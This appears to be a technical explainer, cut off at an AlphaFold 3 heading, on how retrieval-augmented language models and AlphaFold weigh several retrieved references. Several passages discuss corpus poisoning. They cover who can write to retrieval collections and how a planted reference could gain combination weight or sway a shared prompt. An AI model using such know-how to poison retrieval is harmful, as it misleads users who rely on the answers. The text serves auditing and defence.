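# How models weigh several retrieved references, and what happens when some are adversarial

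## How a model answers from retrieved references

A language model's knowledge stops changing when its training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets the model draw on newer or more specialised material without further training. A search component called the retriever selects a few items from an outside collection. The system gives these to the model along with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters do not hold, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

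A reference is one retrieved document, passage or worked example. The retrieved set is the k references that the retriever returns for one question. The designer sets k to a small number, such as 5 or 10.

Changing the collection a model retrieves from can greatly change its answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked a model questions such as who the President of Peru is, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the copies swapped, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The model was not retrained between runs, so for questions like these, someone who edits the collection can largely determine the answers.

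On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google searches, the same system still correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Those answers must have drawn on the model's own parameters, so an auditor can't assume that a claim in an output came from a reference.

### From a question to a retrieved set

Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* has a small example of the search step with actual numbers. EmbeddingGemma is an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding, here 768 numbers long) so that texts with related content get similar lists. In the example, the question is "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the collection has four passages.

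| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Mars has a reddish look and often goes by the name Red Planet | 0.6359 |
| Jupiter is the largest planet and has a red spot | 0.4930 |
| Saturn has rings, and people sometimes mistake it for the Red Planet | 0.4889 |
| Venus resembles Earth in size and lies close to it | 0.3011 |

A system with k = 2 would return the passages on Mars and Jupiter. Of the two, only the Mars passage answers the question. The Jupiter passage ranks second, 0.0041 ahead of the Saturn passage. The retriever computes similarity, the closeness of question and reference in the embedding space, while the designer wants relevance, meaning that the reference bears on the question. A reference can be both similar and relevant and still be false.

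Real collections are much larger. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. They used two encoders, $E_Q$ for questions and $E_P$ for passages, and took as similarity the dot product of the two embeddings (multiply the lists number by number and add up):

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

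The system uses this simple method because it is fast. It can embed all 21 million passages in advance, so when a question arrives it only has to embed the question and look up the k nearest passages in an index. A network that processed the question and passage together could judge the match more precisely, but it would have to run on every passage for every question.

Training the encoders raises the similarity between a question and a passage known to answer it, and lowers the question's similarity to other passages. The trained encoders can then match texts that share few words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a passage about the "villain" Sauron that answers it, a pair that a keyword method would have trouble matching. On Natural Questions, their retriever put a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for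 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method.

BM25, a keyword search method, still came out ahead on SQuAD, a test set whose question writers could see the passage and so tended to reuse its words. Tang and colleagues think keyword search is often safer for names, identifiers and code, and they call a combination of both methods a robust default.

The size of the pieces that documents are split into also matters. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, suggest about 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for question answering and 512 for summarising. So a reference is often a fragment of a longer document, and the sentence that qualified its claim may be in a fragment the retriever did not return.

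### From the retrieved set to an answer

The simplest way to give references to a model is to paste them into its input. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did exactly this with one document at a time, in front of the text that the model was to continue, and left the model itself unchanged. It worked surprisingly well: with retrieval, a model of 6.7 billion parameters predicted text about as well as one of 66 billion from the same family without it. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write the version with several references as

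$$\text{answer} = \text{LLM}(I \oplus z_1 \oplus z_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus z_k \oplus q)$$

where $I$ is an instruction, $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the references, $q$ is the question and $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. In the planet example the model receives the instruction, then the Mars passage, the Jupiter passage and the question, all as one long text. It then generates the answer token by token, with each new token depending on everything before it.

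The formula has no term for how much each reference should count. Some systems include one because they run the model on each reference separately and merge the outputs by an explicit rule. When the references are pasted in instead, nobody writes such a rule, and any weighing happens inside the model.

### Attention

The part of the model that moves information from one position in the text to another is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the design on which most current language models rest. For each position in the text the model computes three vectors, using matrices that it learned in training:

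- a query, which the model uses to score other positions when it updates this one;
- a key, against which it scores the queries of other positions;
- a value, the content that this position can pass on.

(This "query" is a vector inside the model and has nothing to do with the user's question, which the retrieval literature also likes to call a query.)

To update one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on. Each product, after scaling, is a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once:

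$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values as rows, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax itself gives a position with score $s_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

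The weights this function produces depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so a position can lose much of its weight when a higher-scoring position is added, even if its own score stays the same. For example, if a fourth position is added with a score of 4, it takes 0.83 of the weight, and the former leader drops from 0.67 to 0.11.

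A document has no single attention weight. Attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads, within each of the model's many layers, and each head computes its own weights. The original transformer had 8 heads in each attention step and 6 layers in the part that writes the output, so it computed 48 separate sets of weights over the input for every output token. A passage also contains many tokens, each with its own weight in every set. A ten-token answer from two passages of 130 tokens each would involve 10 × 48 × 260 = 124,800 weights, even in this model, which is tiny by present standards.

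Reporting one figure per document therefore requires choosing how to combine these attention weights. Choudhary and colleagues average over all layers and heads, then add up the weights from the answer's tokens to the most-attended tokens in each passage. That's a reasonable choice, but a different one could rank the passages differently. They also state that they do not claim the figure is a causal measure of a passage's influence, which is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered the passage. Whether attention tracks influence has to be tested empirically.

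### The same design in other systems

Documents are the most familiar kind of reference, but a prompt can also include a few solved examples of the task, from which the model learns what to do. This is called in-context learning, and Ram and colleagues name it as the inspiration for their method. A system can retrieve those examples by their similarity to the present case. *RARe* (2024) trains the retriever itself to use similar examples in its own input.

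Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, often keep a memory of earlier work and retrieve from it later. Tang and colleagues also describe systems that retrieve from their own past outputs, and agents that decide when to search, what to search for and when to stop. When agents control the search, the retrieved set grows over several rounds, and what they find in the first round can affect what they look for in the second.

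References don't have to be text either. Protein structure predictors can use known structures of related proteins, called templates, as references for a new protein. Google DeepMind's EmbeddingGemma 2 places text, images, video and audio in a single embedding space, so a typed question can retrieve a recording.

These systems all have a collection, a way to select items from it, and a model that conditions its output on several selected items at once. They differ widely in who can add to the collection.

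### Where an outsider can write

Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength that their collection is "human-writable", meaning that an operator can update the system's information by editing documents. But other people can often edit them too. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) list ways an attacker could add or change documents. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Anyone can also put up a website or post false news for a web-based system to retrieve, and an employee can add a file to a company's shared store.

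*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. It notes that an attacker does not need to alter the model or the user's visible prompt. Of the 64 attack papers it classifies, 42 describe attacks that get content into the collection before retrieval, and 5 describe attacks that tamper with the search. Attackers can also write to an agent's memory, and several of these attacks plant records there that the agent will retrieve in a later task.

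A misleading reference is one that pushes the output towards an error, whether or not its author intended it to. An outdated encyclopaedia article can be misleading in this sense. An adversarial reference is a misleading reference that someone deliberately wrote or placed so that the retriever would return it and the output would change. Putting such references into a collection is called corpus poisoning. The attacker has to get the retriever to return the reference and then get the model to use it, usually in competition with honest references in the same retrieved set.

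### How researchers score these systems

Four measures are common in experiments on this problem. Two of them are accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and attack success rate, the share of tested questions for which the output contains what the attacker wanted. An answer can be wrong without being the attacker's answer, so the two do not add up to 100%. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because a system that replied "I don't know" to everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

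The other two measures apply to detectors, which give each reference (or each retrieved set) a suspicion score. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

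Small false-positive rates add up over several references. With ten harmless references per question and a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector whose errors were independent would flag at least one of them in about 40% of questions. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a detector in use runs at only one.

If the collection in the planets example also held a confident, well-written passage claiming that the Red Planet is Saturn, that passage would probably score high on similarity and could easily reach the model next to the passage on Mars. The model would then have two contradictory references, no written rule for choosing between them, and many thousands of attention weights that nobody set by hand. What decides which reference prevails when several disagree, and can anyone check?

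## Rules for combining several references

Which reference prevails depends largely on where in the computation the system combines the references. When a system runs the model once for each reference and averages the results, an explicit formula determines each reference's share of the output, called its combination weight, and an auditor can print that weight. The rules whose weights are easiest to read come first below.

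### Interpolating with nearest neighbours

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) presents kNN-LM, a system in which each reference is a single token together with the text that preceded it. The system builds its collection by running a language model once over a large body of text. At every position, it stores the model's vector for the text so far with the token that followed. The main experiment stores 103 million such pairs.

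To predict the next token of a new text, the system then

1. computes the vector for the text so far;
2. finds the k stored vectors nearest to it (k is 1,024 in the main experiments);
3. turns the k distances into weights with a softmax, so that nearer neighbours get more;
4. adds up the weights of all neighbours that have the same next token;
5. mixes the result with the model's own prediction.

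If $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour i and $v_i$ is the token stored with it, steps 3 and 4 are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}, \qquad p_{\text{kNN}}(y|x) = \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} w_i$$

and step 5 is

$$p(y|x) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y|x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y|x)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer tunes on held-out text. The combination weight of neighbour i is $\lambda w_i$.

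Suppose three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 and have the stored tokens "Mars", "Saturn" and "Mars". The weights $w_i$ are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the Saturn neighbour adds 0.065 to the probability of "Saturn", and an auditor can trace that 0.065 to one position in one stored text.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the references improved prediction. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, fell from 18.65 to 16.12 on a Wikipedia test set without further training. A model trained only on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels and other books. Storing book text in the collection lowered this to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89.

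The best $\lambda$ was 0.25 in the first of these experiments and 0.65 in the second. $\lambda$ caps the total probability that the references can add to any token. At 0.25, neighbours that all carried the same wrong token would add only 0.25 to its probability. At 0.65, they would make it the most likely token whatever the model predicted. So the references get more weight when the model predicts the subject less well, which makes sense for accuracy but leaves the model less able to correct a bad collection. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that the best $\lambda$ rises as the collection grows.

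Within that cap, a single neighbour can receive almost all the weight. In one of the paper's examples, several neighbours matched the phrase "impact on the", and nearly all the weight went to the most relevant one. That helped the prediction, but the formula would equally favour any stored text that happened to lie much closer than the rest.

Wu and colleagues describe later variants, mostly in machine translation, that compute a new $\lambda$ for each prediction from signals such as the model's confidence. An auditor can still read the weight in these systems, but has to log it for every token.

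### Averaging over whole documents

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, applied an explicit weight to whole passages. They trained a model to fill in words missing from a text, with help from Wikipedia passages that a retriever supplied. Their method treats the question of which passage to use as an unknown and averages over the possibilities, an operation that probability theory calls marginalisation:

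$$p(y|x) = \sum_{z} p(z|x)\; p(y|z,x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ an output and $z$ a passage. To evaluate the formula, the system runs the model on the input with one passage at a time, which gives $p(y|z,x)$, and multiplies each result by the weight of that passage. The weight is a softmax over similarities:

$$p(z|x) = \frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{f(x,z')}}$$

where $f(x,z)$ is the dot product of the two embeddings. In principle the sum covers millions of passages. In practice the system keeps the k with the highest weights, which Guu and colleagues consider reasonable if most of the others have weights near zero.

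Take three references with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Given the first or the second, the model assigns a certain wrong answer a probability of 0.1. Given the third, it assigns it 0.9. The mixture is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

Now let the weight of the third reference rise to 0.6 while the others shrink in proportion, to 0.25 and 0.15:

$$0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

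The content of the references is the same in both calculations. If only one other answer is possible, the system would give the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, switching when the third reference's weight crosses 0.5. Raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.6 takes an increase of about 1.8 in the reference's score $f(x,z)$. The formula does not rule out such an increase, because a dot product has no fixed upper limit.

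As long as its weight stays at 0.2, though, the third reference can do only limited damage. Even if it made the model certain of the wrong answer, the probability of that answer in the mixture would rise to only 0.28.

Besides each reference's weight, an auditor may want to know how much of the wrong answer's probability came from that reference. The third reference supplied 0.18 of the 0.26, or 69%, although its weight was only 0.2. In probability theory, the 0.2 is a prior and the 69% is a posterior. The prior depends only on the input and the retrieved passages, so the system can compute it before generating anything. The posterior also depends on which output the auditor is examining.

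#### How training sets the weights

Nobody labelled passages as helpful or unhelpful for REALM. The retriever learned from the model's success at predicting the missing words. When $y$ is the correct output, a training step pushes the score of each passage up or down in proportion to

$$r(z) = p(z|x)\; \frac{p(y|z,x) - p(y|x)}{p(y|x)}$$

which is positive when the passage makes the correct output more likely than the mixture does. Suppose the right answer in the example above has the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so that the mixture gives it 0.74. Then $r$ is about +0.11 for the first reference, +0.06 for the second and −0.17 for the third, and training lowers the third one's score.

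This protects against passages that mislead during training. But the weight formula has no term for whether a passage is true, so a passage added later gets its weight only from the trained embeddings, which measure how similar it is to the kind of passage that helped during training.

Guu and colleagues also added an empty document to each retrieved set, so the model could assign weight to it when the input required no outside information. Without such an option, the softmax would split a total weight of 1 among the k passages even if all of them were useless.

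#### One document for the whole answer, or for each token

Lewis and colleagues tried two versions of this average when they introduced RAG. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the complete answer under each document and then averages:

$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x) \prod_{i} p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token averages at every token and then multiplies:

$$p(y|x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z} p(z|x)\; p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

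RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token use the same weights $p(z|x)$, but they differ when an answer needs something from two documents. Suppose two documents have weights of 0.5 each and the answer has two tokens. The first document gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token is therefore much more likely to produce a text that no single document supports.

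A user may want different documents to dominate different parts of an answer. In one task, the system had to write a quiz clue whose answer was Hemingway, and its clue named two of his novels. One document dominated the posterior when the system began generating *The Sun Also Rises*, and another did when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. The posterior flattened after the first token of each title, which suggested to Lewis and colleagues that the model could complete the titles from its own parameters. They tested this by giving the opening words to a model without retrieval, and it completed the title. For an auditor, this means that a document can settle an answer at a single token and look unimportant at every later token.

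RAG-Token's formula creates a weakness because, under every document, the prediction for each token depends on the tokens already generated. Once one document has put a wrong word into the answer, the model must continue from that word even when it conditions on an honest document. In RAG-Sequence, an honest document still lowers the probability of the whole wrong answer, because the model gives that first wrong word a low probability under that document.

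RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token scored about the same on Natural Questions, at 44.5% and 44.1%. RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues. It is also easier to run, since the system can generate from the averaged probabilities as it would from any model's. RAG-Sequence needs a separate search for good answers under each document, then extra runs to score each candidate under the documents that did not produce it. Lewis and colleagues offer a shortcut that counts those missing scores as zero.

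#### With a model that nobody can retrain

REALM and RAG both adjust the model's parameters, which someone who only rents access to a model can't do. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) showed that the averaging works without changing the parameters. REPLUG puts each document in front of the input, sends the k resulting texts to an unmodified model, and averages the k predictions for the next token. It needs only the model's output probabilities. With ten Wikipedia documents per question, the score of OpenAI's Codex model on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 68.3% to 71.4%.

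The weights again come from a softmax over similarities, but the similarity is now the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which lies between −1 and 1. One reference can therefore have at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In practice the ratio would be far smaller. A REPLUG system that retrieved the four planet passages from the earlier example would weight them as follows.

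| Passage | Weight under the REPLUG formula | Weight with the similarities divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Jupiter | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Saturn | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Venus | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The weights in the middle column are nearly equal, although only the Mars passage answers the question. In the right-hand column, the scores are divided by a number called the temperature before the softmax, which stretches or shrinks the differences between them. REPLUG (Shi et al.) uses a temperature of 0.1 to train a retriever, but its formula for combining predictions has none. The choice of temperature affects security as well as accuracy. With nearly equal weights, a misleading reference gains little by being more similar to the question than the other references are, but several misleading references would still outweigh the rest.

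Another limit of averaging separate runs is that a token's weighted average probability never exceeds the highest probability any single run gives it. If one passage names the author of a book and another gives that author's birthplace, neither passage alone lets the model answer where the book's author was born, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing information at the first token of the answer.

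### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, still processed each reference separately but combined them inside the model. Their design, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), uses a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns input text into vectors, one per token, and the decoder attends to those vectors as it writes the output. This attention is called cross-attention.

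FiD joins each passage with its title and the question, and encodes each of these texts on its own. It then places all the encoded passages end to end and gives them to the decoder:

$$\text{answer} = D\left(\left[E(\tilde p_1);\, E(\tilde p_2);\, \dots;\, E(\tilde p_k)\right]\right)$$

where $\tilde p_i$ is a passage with its title and the question, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The encoded vectors of one passage contain nothing from the others. In the decoder, all the tokens of all the passages compete in one softmax. The order of the passages has no effect on the output, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out, because the encoder has no information about where a passage stands in the list.

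Izacard and Grave gave the decoder 100 passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, whereas most systems that copy an answer from one passage peaked at 10 to 20. The smaller FiD model scored 48.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. Izacard and Grave attribute the higher score to using more passages and processing them jointly, but the two systems also started from different pre-trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule.

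FiD learns how to weigh passages during training, and what it learns depends on the number of passages it trains with. A model trained with 5 passages per question scored 37.8% when tested with 100, while a model trained and tested with 100 scored 46.5%. After 1,000 more training steps with 100 passages, the first model scored 45.0%. So the first model already had most of the skill it needed, but had not learned to pick out the useful passages among a hundred.

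FiD has no combination weight that an auditor could look up, only the separate attention weights in each of the decoder's heads and layers.

### Attention scores as a signal for the retriever

One can still pool those numbers into a score per passage. Training a retriever normally requires pairs of questions and passages that answer them, which are expensive to collect. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) proposed using the pooled scores from FiD as labels instead, on the hypothesis that passages whose tokens receive more attention are more relevant to the question.

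The paper scores a passage by averaging the pre-softmax attention scores from the first output token to all the passage's tokens, over all layers and heads. (One formula in the paper has a maximum where the text and the results table have an average.) A passage's score depends on the other passages in the set because the decoder processes them jointly.

Before any training, they checked how FiD's accuracy on Natural Questions changed when it read fewer passages. With 100 retrieved passages, it scored 48.2%. Accuracy dropped to 42.9% when they kept only the 10 passages that the retriever ranked highest, but only to 46.8% when they kept the 10 with the highest attention scores. On average, then, the 90 passages with the least attention contributed little to accuracy.

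They then trained the retriever so that the softmax of its scores would match the softmax of the attention scores. They used the new retriever to fetch new passages, trained FiD again on those, and repeated the cycle. When the first passages came from keyword search, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 41.2% to 46.8% after one round and 47.9% after two, then fell to 46.2% after a third. Starting from a good trained retriever, the method raised the larger FiD model's accuracy from 51.4% to 54.4% on Natural Questions and from 67.6% to 72.5% on TriviaQA.

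The pooling method had little effect on accuracy. Izacard and Grave tried taking maxima instead of averages, using a subset of layers, and using all output tokens instead of the first, and accuracy stayed between 45.8% and 46.8%. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a usable retriever, but it doesn't show whether the different methods agree about a particular question, which an auditor would need to know.

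Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, measured how FiD's attention to the most relevant passage varies across decoder layers and over the course of an answer. They gave FiD 100 passages for each of 1,000 questions that call for long answers, always including the passage known to be most relevant. For every decoder layer and output token, they selected the 10% of input tokens with the most attention and counted how many came from that passage. The share was highest in the second and third layers. In most layers it peaked around the twentieth output token and then declined. In the second layer, the relevant passage kept a clearly larger share than any other passage throughout the answer.

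Attention was higher on the right passage, but how much higher depended on the layer and on how much of the answer the model had generated. Izacard and Grave, working with answers of a few words, got their best retriever by reading attention at the first output token. For the long answers that Berchansky and colleagues studied, a later point worked better. An auditor who copied the settings from one task to the other could get a weaker signal without noticing.

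Both studies used ordinary retrieved passages, so neither tested what happens when someone writes a passage to attract the model's attention. Izacard and Grave explicitly assume that attention is a good proxy for usefulness. With distillation, if passages attracted attention for some other reason, the retriever would learn to fetch more of them.

### Chunked cross-attention

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, combined references by cross-attention too, but repeated the retrieval as the text grew. Their model, RETRO, divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk it

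1. searches a collection for the k pieces of text most similar to that chunk, called neighbours;
2. takes each neighbour together with the 64 tokens that follow it in its original document, which makes 128 tokens per reference;
3. encodes each of these references separately, with some attention to the chunk that prompted the search;
4. lets the tokens of the next chunk attend to all k encoded references.

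For the fourth step, RETRO lines up all the tokens from all k references and computes one softmax across them. If $h$ is the vector at the current position and the rows of $Y$ are the encoded tokens of all the references, the operation is

$$\text{CA}(h, Y) = \text{softmax}\left(Y K Q^\top h\right)\, Y V$$

where $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are learned matrices. Adding up the softmax weights over the 128 tokens of one reference gives that reference's share, but only for one head, in one layer, at one position. RETRO performs this step in every third layer from the sixth onwards.

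RETRO encodes references separately, so the compute needed to use them grows only in proportion to their number. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), which reimplemented RETRO, attributes this design to the fact that self-attention's compute grows quadratically with input length. RETRO's predictions kept improving up to about 40 retrieved neighbours and then got worse. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest this may be because the additional neighbours were of lower quality.

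Even when text is divided into chunks, a reference can influence tokens that don't attend to it directly. The tokens of one chunk can cross-attend only to the references retrieved for the previous chunk, but ordinary self-attention still connects each chunk to all the earlier ones. A reference retrieved near the beginning can therefore affect a sentence written hundreds of tokens later, and an auditor who read only the cross-attention at that sentence would miss the reference's influence.

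With a collection of 2 trillion tokens to retrieve from, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on a standard set of test texts with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. But the builder has to train a model with these extra layers, or at least retrofit an existing one, so anyone who doesn't control the model can't use this method.

### Concatenation in the prompt

Pasting all the references into one prompt, or concatenation, requires no such access and has become the usual method. In a revised survey that cites work from 2026, Wu and colleagues write that when builders can reach a model only through a provider's interface, they can usually control just what goes into the prompt. They also write that systems mixing several combining rules most often build on concatenation. The survey doesn't count deployed systems, so it is only indirect evidence that concatenation is the usual method, but it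 fits Tang and colleagues' definition of today's RAG as a frozen model coupled to an outside collection. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) presents REALM, the original RAG, kNN-LM and RETRO as earlier lines of work.

(Wu and colleagues file REALM and the original RAG under concatenation as well, because both systems join a document to the input text. Each run in those systems contains only one document, however, and the explicit average comes afterwards.)

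Most current models are decoder-only, so each token in a prompt with k references can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the second reference's tokens can attend to the first reference, so their vectors carry some of its content into the next layer. There, the third reference's tokens can attend to both, and this mixing continues through the later layers. By the time the model writes its answer, the vectors at the third reference's positions combine information from the question's instruction and all three references.

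When references are concatenated, a combination weight is hard even to define, because information from one reference can mix into the vectors of another. Suppose an output token gives 60% of its attention in some head to the positions of the third reference. Some of the information it takes from those positions may have come from the first reference, so the attention weight doesn't necessarily show where the information originated. FiD avoids this problem at the encoded passages because their vectors don't mix before the decoder reads them.

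As in any transformer, attention also runs in many heads and layers, and nothing in the design adds their weights into one total share for each reference.

With a shared prompt, the model can compare references. It can connect the passage that names an author with the passage that gives her birthplace. If one passage reports that a figure in another has been corrected, the model can use the corrected figure. REPLUG can do neither, because no single run contains both passages. But in a shared prompt, a misleading reference can also change how the model uses the honest ones. In the worked average, the honest references gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.1 whatever the third one contained, and their weights limited how far the third could shift the result. A shared prompt guarantees neither. Some designs restore part of the separation by masking attention between documents or by taking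 a vote among separately generated answers.

The order of the references can matter too. Wu and colleagues warn that models may make poor use of relevant information in the middle of a long input, so the same references in a different order could lead to a different answer. The formulas for REALM, RAG and REPLUG give the same result in any order.

Concatenation is also expensive for long inputs. If $L_q$ is the length of the question and $L_i$ that of reference i, the cost of self-attention grows with

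$$\left(L_q + \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\right)^2$$

Encoding ten 128-token references together produces an input of 1,280 tokens, with about 1.6 million pairs of positions to compare. Encoding them separately leaves about 164,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues rate joint encoding high in memory use and delay but low in the effort it takes to build, and developers seem to have decided that ease of building matters most.

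### The rules side by side

In the table, a weight is explicit if the system computes it for each reference using a written formula. The third column covers only the references' own texts. It excludes the words already generated, through which one reference can affect another whenever a system combines predictions token by token.

| Rule | Weight of a reference | Can references affect one another before they are combined? | Cost as k grows |
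|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Explicit: softmax of negative distance, times $\lambda$ | No | One model run, plus a search for k stored vectors |
| REALM, RAG-Sequence, RAG-Token | Explicit: softmax of similarity | No | k model runs; RAG-Sequence can need more to score candidate answers |
| REPLUG | Explicit: softmax of cosine similarity, always within a factor of 7.4 | No | k model runs |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Implicit: cross-attention in every decoder layer and head | No, the encoder processes each one separately | Proportional to k |
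| RETRO | Implicit: cross-attention in every third layer from the sixth | No, the encoder processes each one separately | Proportional to k |
| Concatenation in the prompt | Implicit: self-attention in all layers and heads | Yes, later references take in content from earlier ones | One model run, with attention cost growing as the square of total length |

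## Protein structure templates as references

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, also conditions on a few retrieved references, and its second and third versions combine them differently. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the residues, and it can use the known structures of related proteins, called templates, as a starting point.

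*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, which finds its templates by comparing sequences. The system first collects the sequences of related proteins from large databases and aligns them residue by residue to produce a multiple sequence alignment. A program called HHSearch then looks for matches among proteins of known structure, and the system keeps the top four, according to UVA Research Computing's *Pipeline and Architecture*. HHSearch can match distant relatives that share few residues because it compares profiles, which list how likely each of the 20 amino acids is at each position in a family of proteins.

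*The Illustrated AlphaFold*, a walkthrough of AlphaFold 3, likens this search to retrieval-augmented generation, though biologists were modelling proteins on templates long before that term existed. Both methods have the same main weakness, which is that a close match can still be the wrong reference. The search ranks templates by sequence, but many proteins change shape as they work, so a closely related protein can have the wrong shape for the question.

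Good templates are associated with good predictions. *Protein structure and folding pathway prediction based on remote homologs recognition* compares structures by TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 274 test proteins whose first template scored at least 0.7, AlphaFold 2 predicted 88% with a score of 0.9 or more. This correlation doesn't show that the templates improved the predictions, because a protein with a good template may also have many known relatives in the alignment.

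### AlphaFold 2 attends over the templates

The network has a table called the pair representation, which holds one vector for every pair of residues, with information about how the two are positioned relative to each other. It converts each template separately into a table with the same layout. Then, at every residue pair, it computes attention weights over the templates, a step Jumper and colleagues call template pointwise attention.

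For residues i and j, the query $q_{ij}$ comes from the pair representation, while the key $k_{s,ij}$ and value $v_{s,ij}$ come from template s at the same pair. With $c$ as the length of a key, the weights and the combined vector are

$$w_{s,ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}\cdot k_{s,ij}/\sqrt{c}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{q_{ij}\cdot k_{s',ij}/\sqrt{c}}}, \qquad u_{ij} = \sum_s w_{s,ij}\, v_{s,ij}$$

The network does this in several heads, joins the results and adds them to the pair representation. This is a form of cross-attention, as in Fusion-in-Decoder, but the softmax runs over at most four templates instead of thousands of tokens.

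Suppose the four templates have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 at one residue pair. The first gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get 0.10 each. At another pair, a different template may score highest, so the network can rely mainly on one template in one part of the protein and on another elsewhere. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 ordered pairs, each with its own weights in every head, so a template has no single combination weight here either.

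Because the weights at each pair add up to 1, if the system supplies only one template, that template has a weight of 1 everywhere, however poor it is. The model can then discount a bad template only in the value vectors or in the network's 48 later blocks.

Templates also enter the network by a second route. The part that processes the alignment receives one extra row for each template, next to the rows for related sequences. An auditor who logged only the template attention weights would miss any information from these extra rows.

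### AlphaFold 3 averages them

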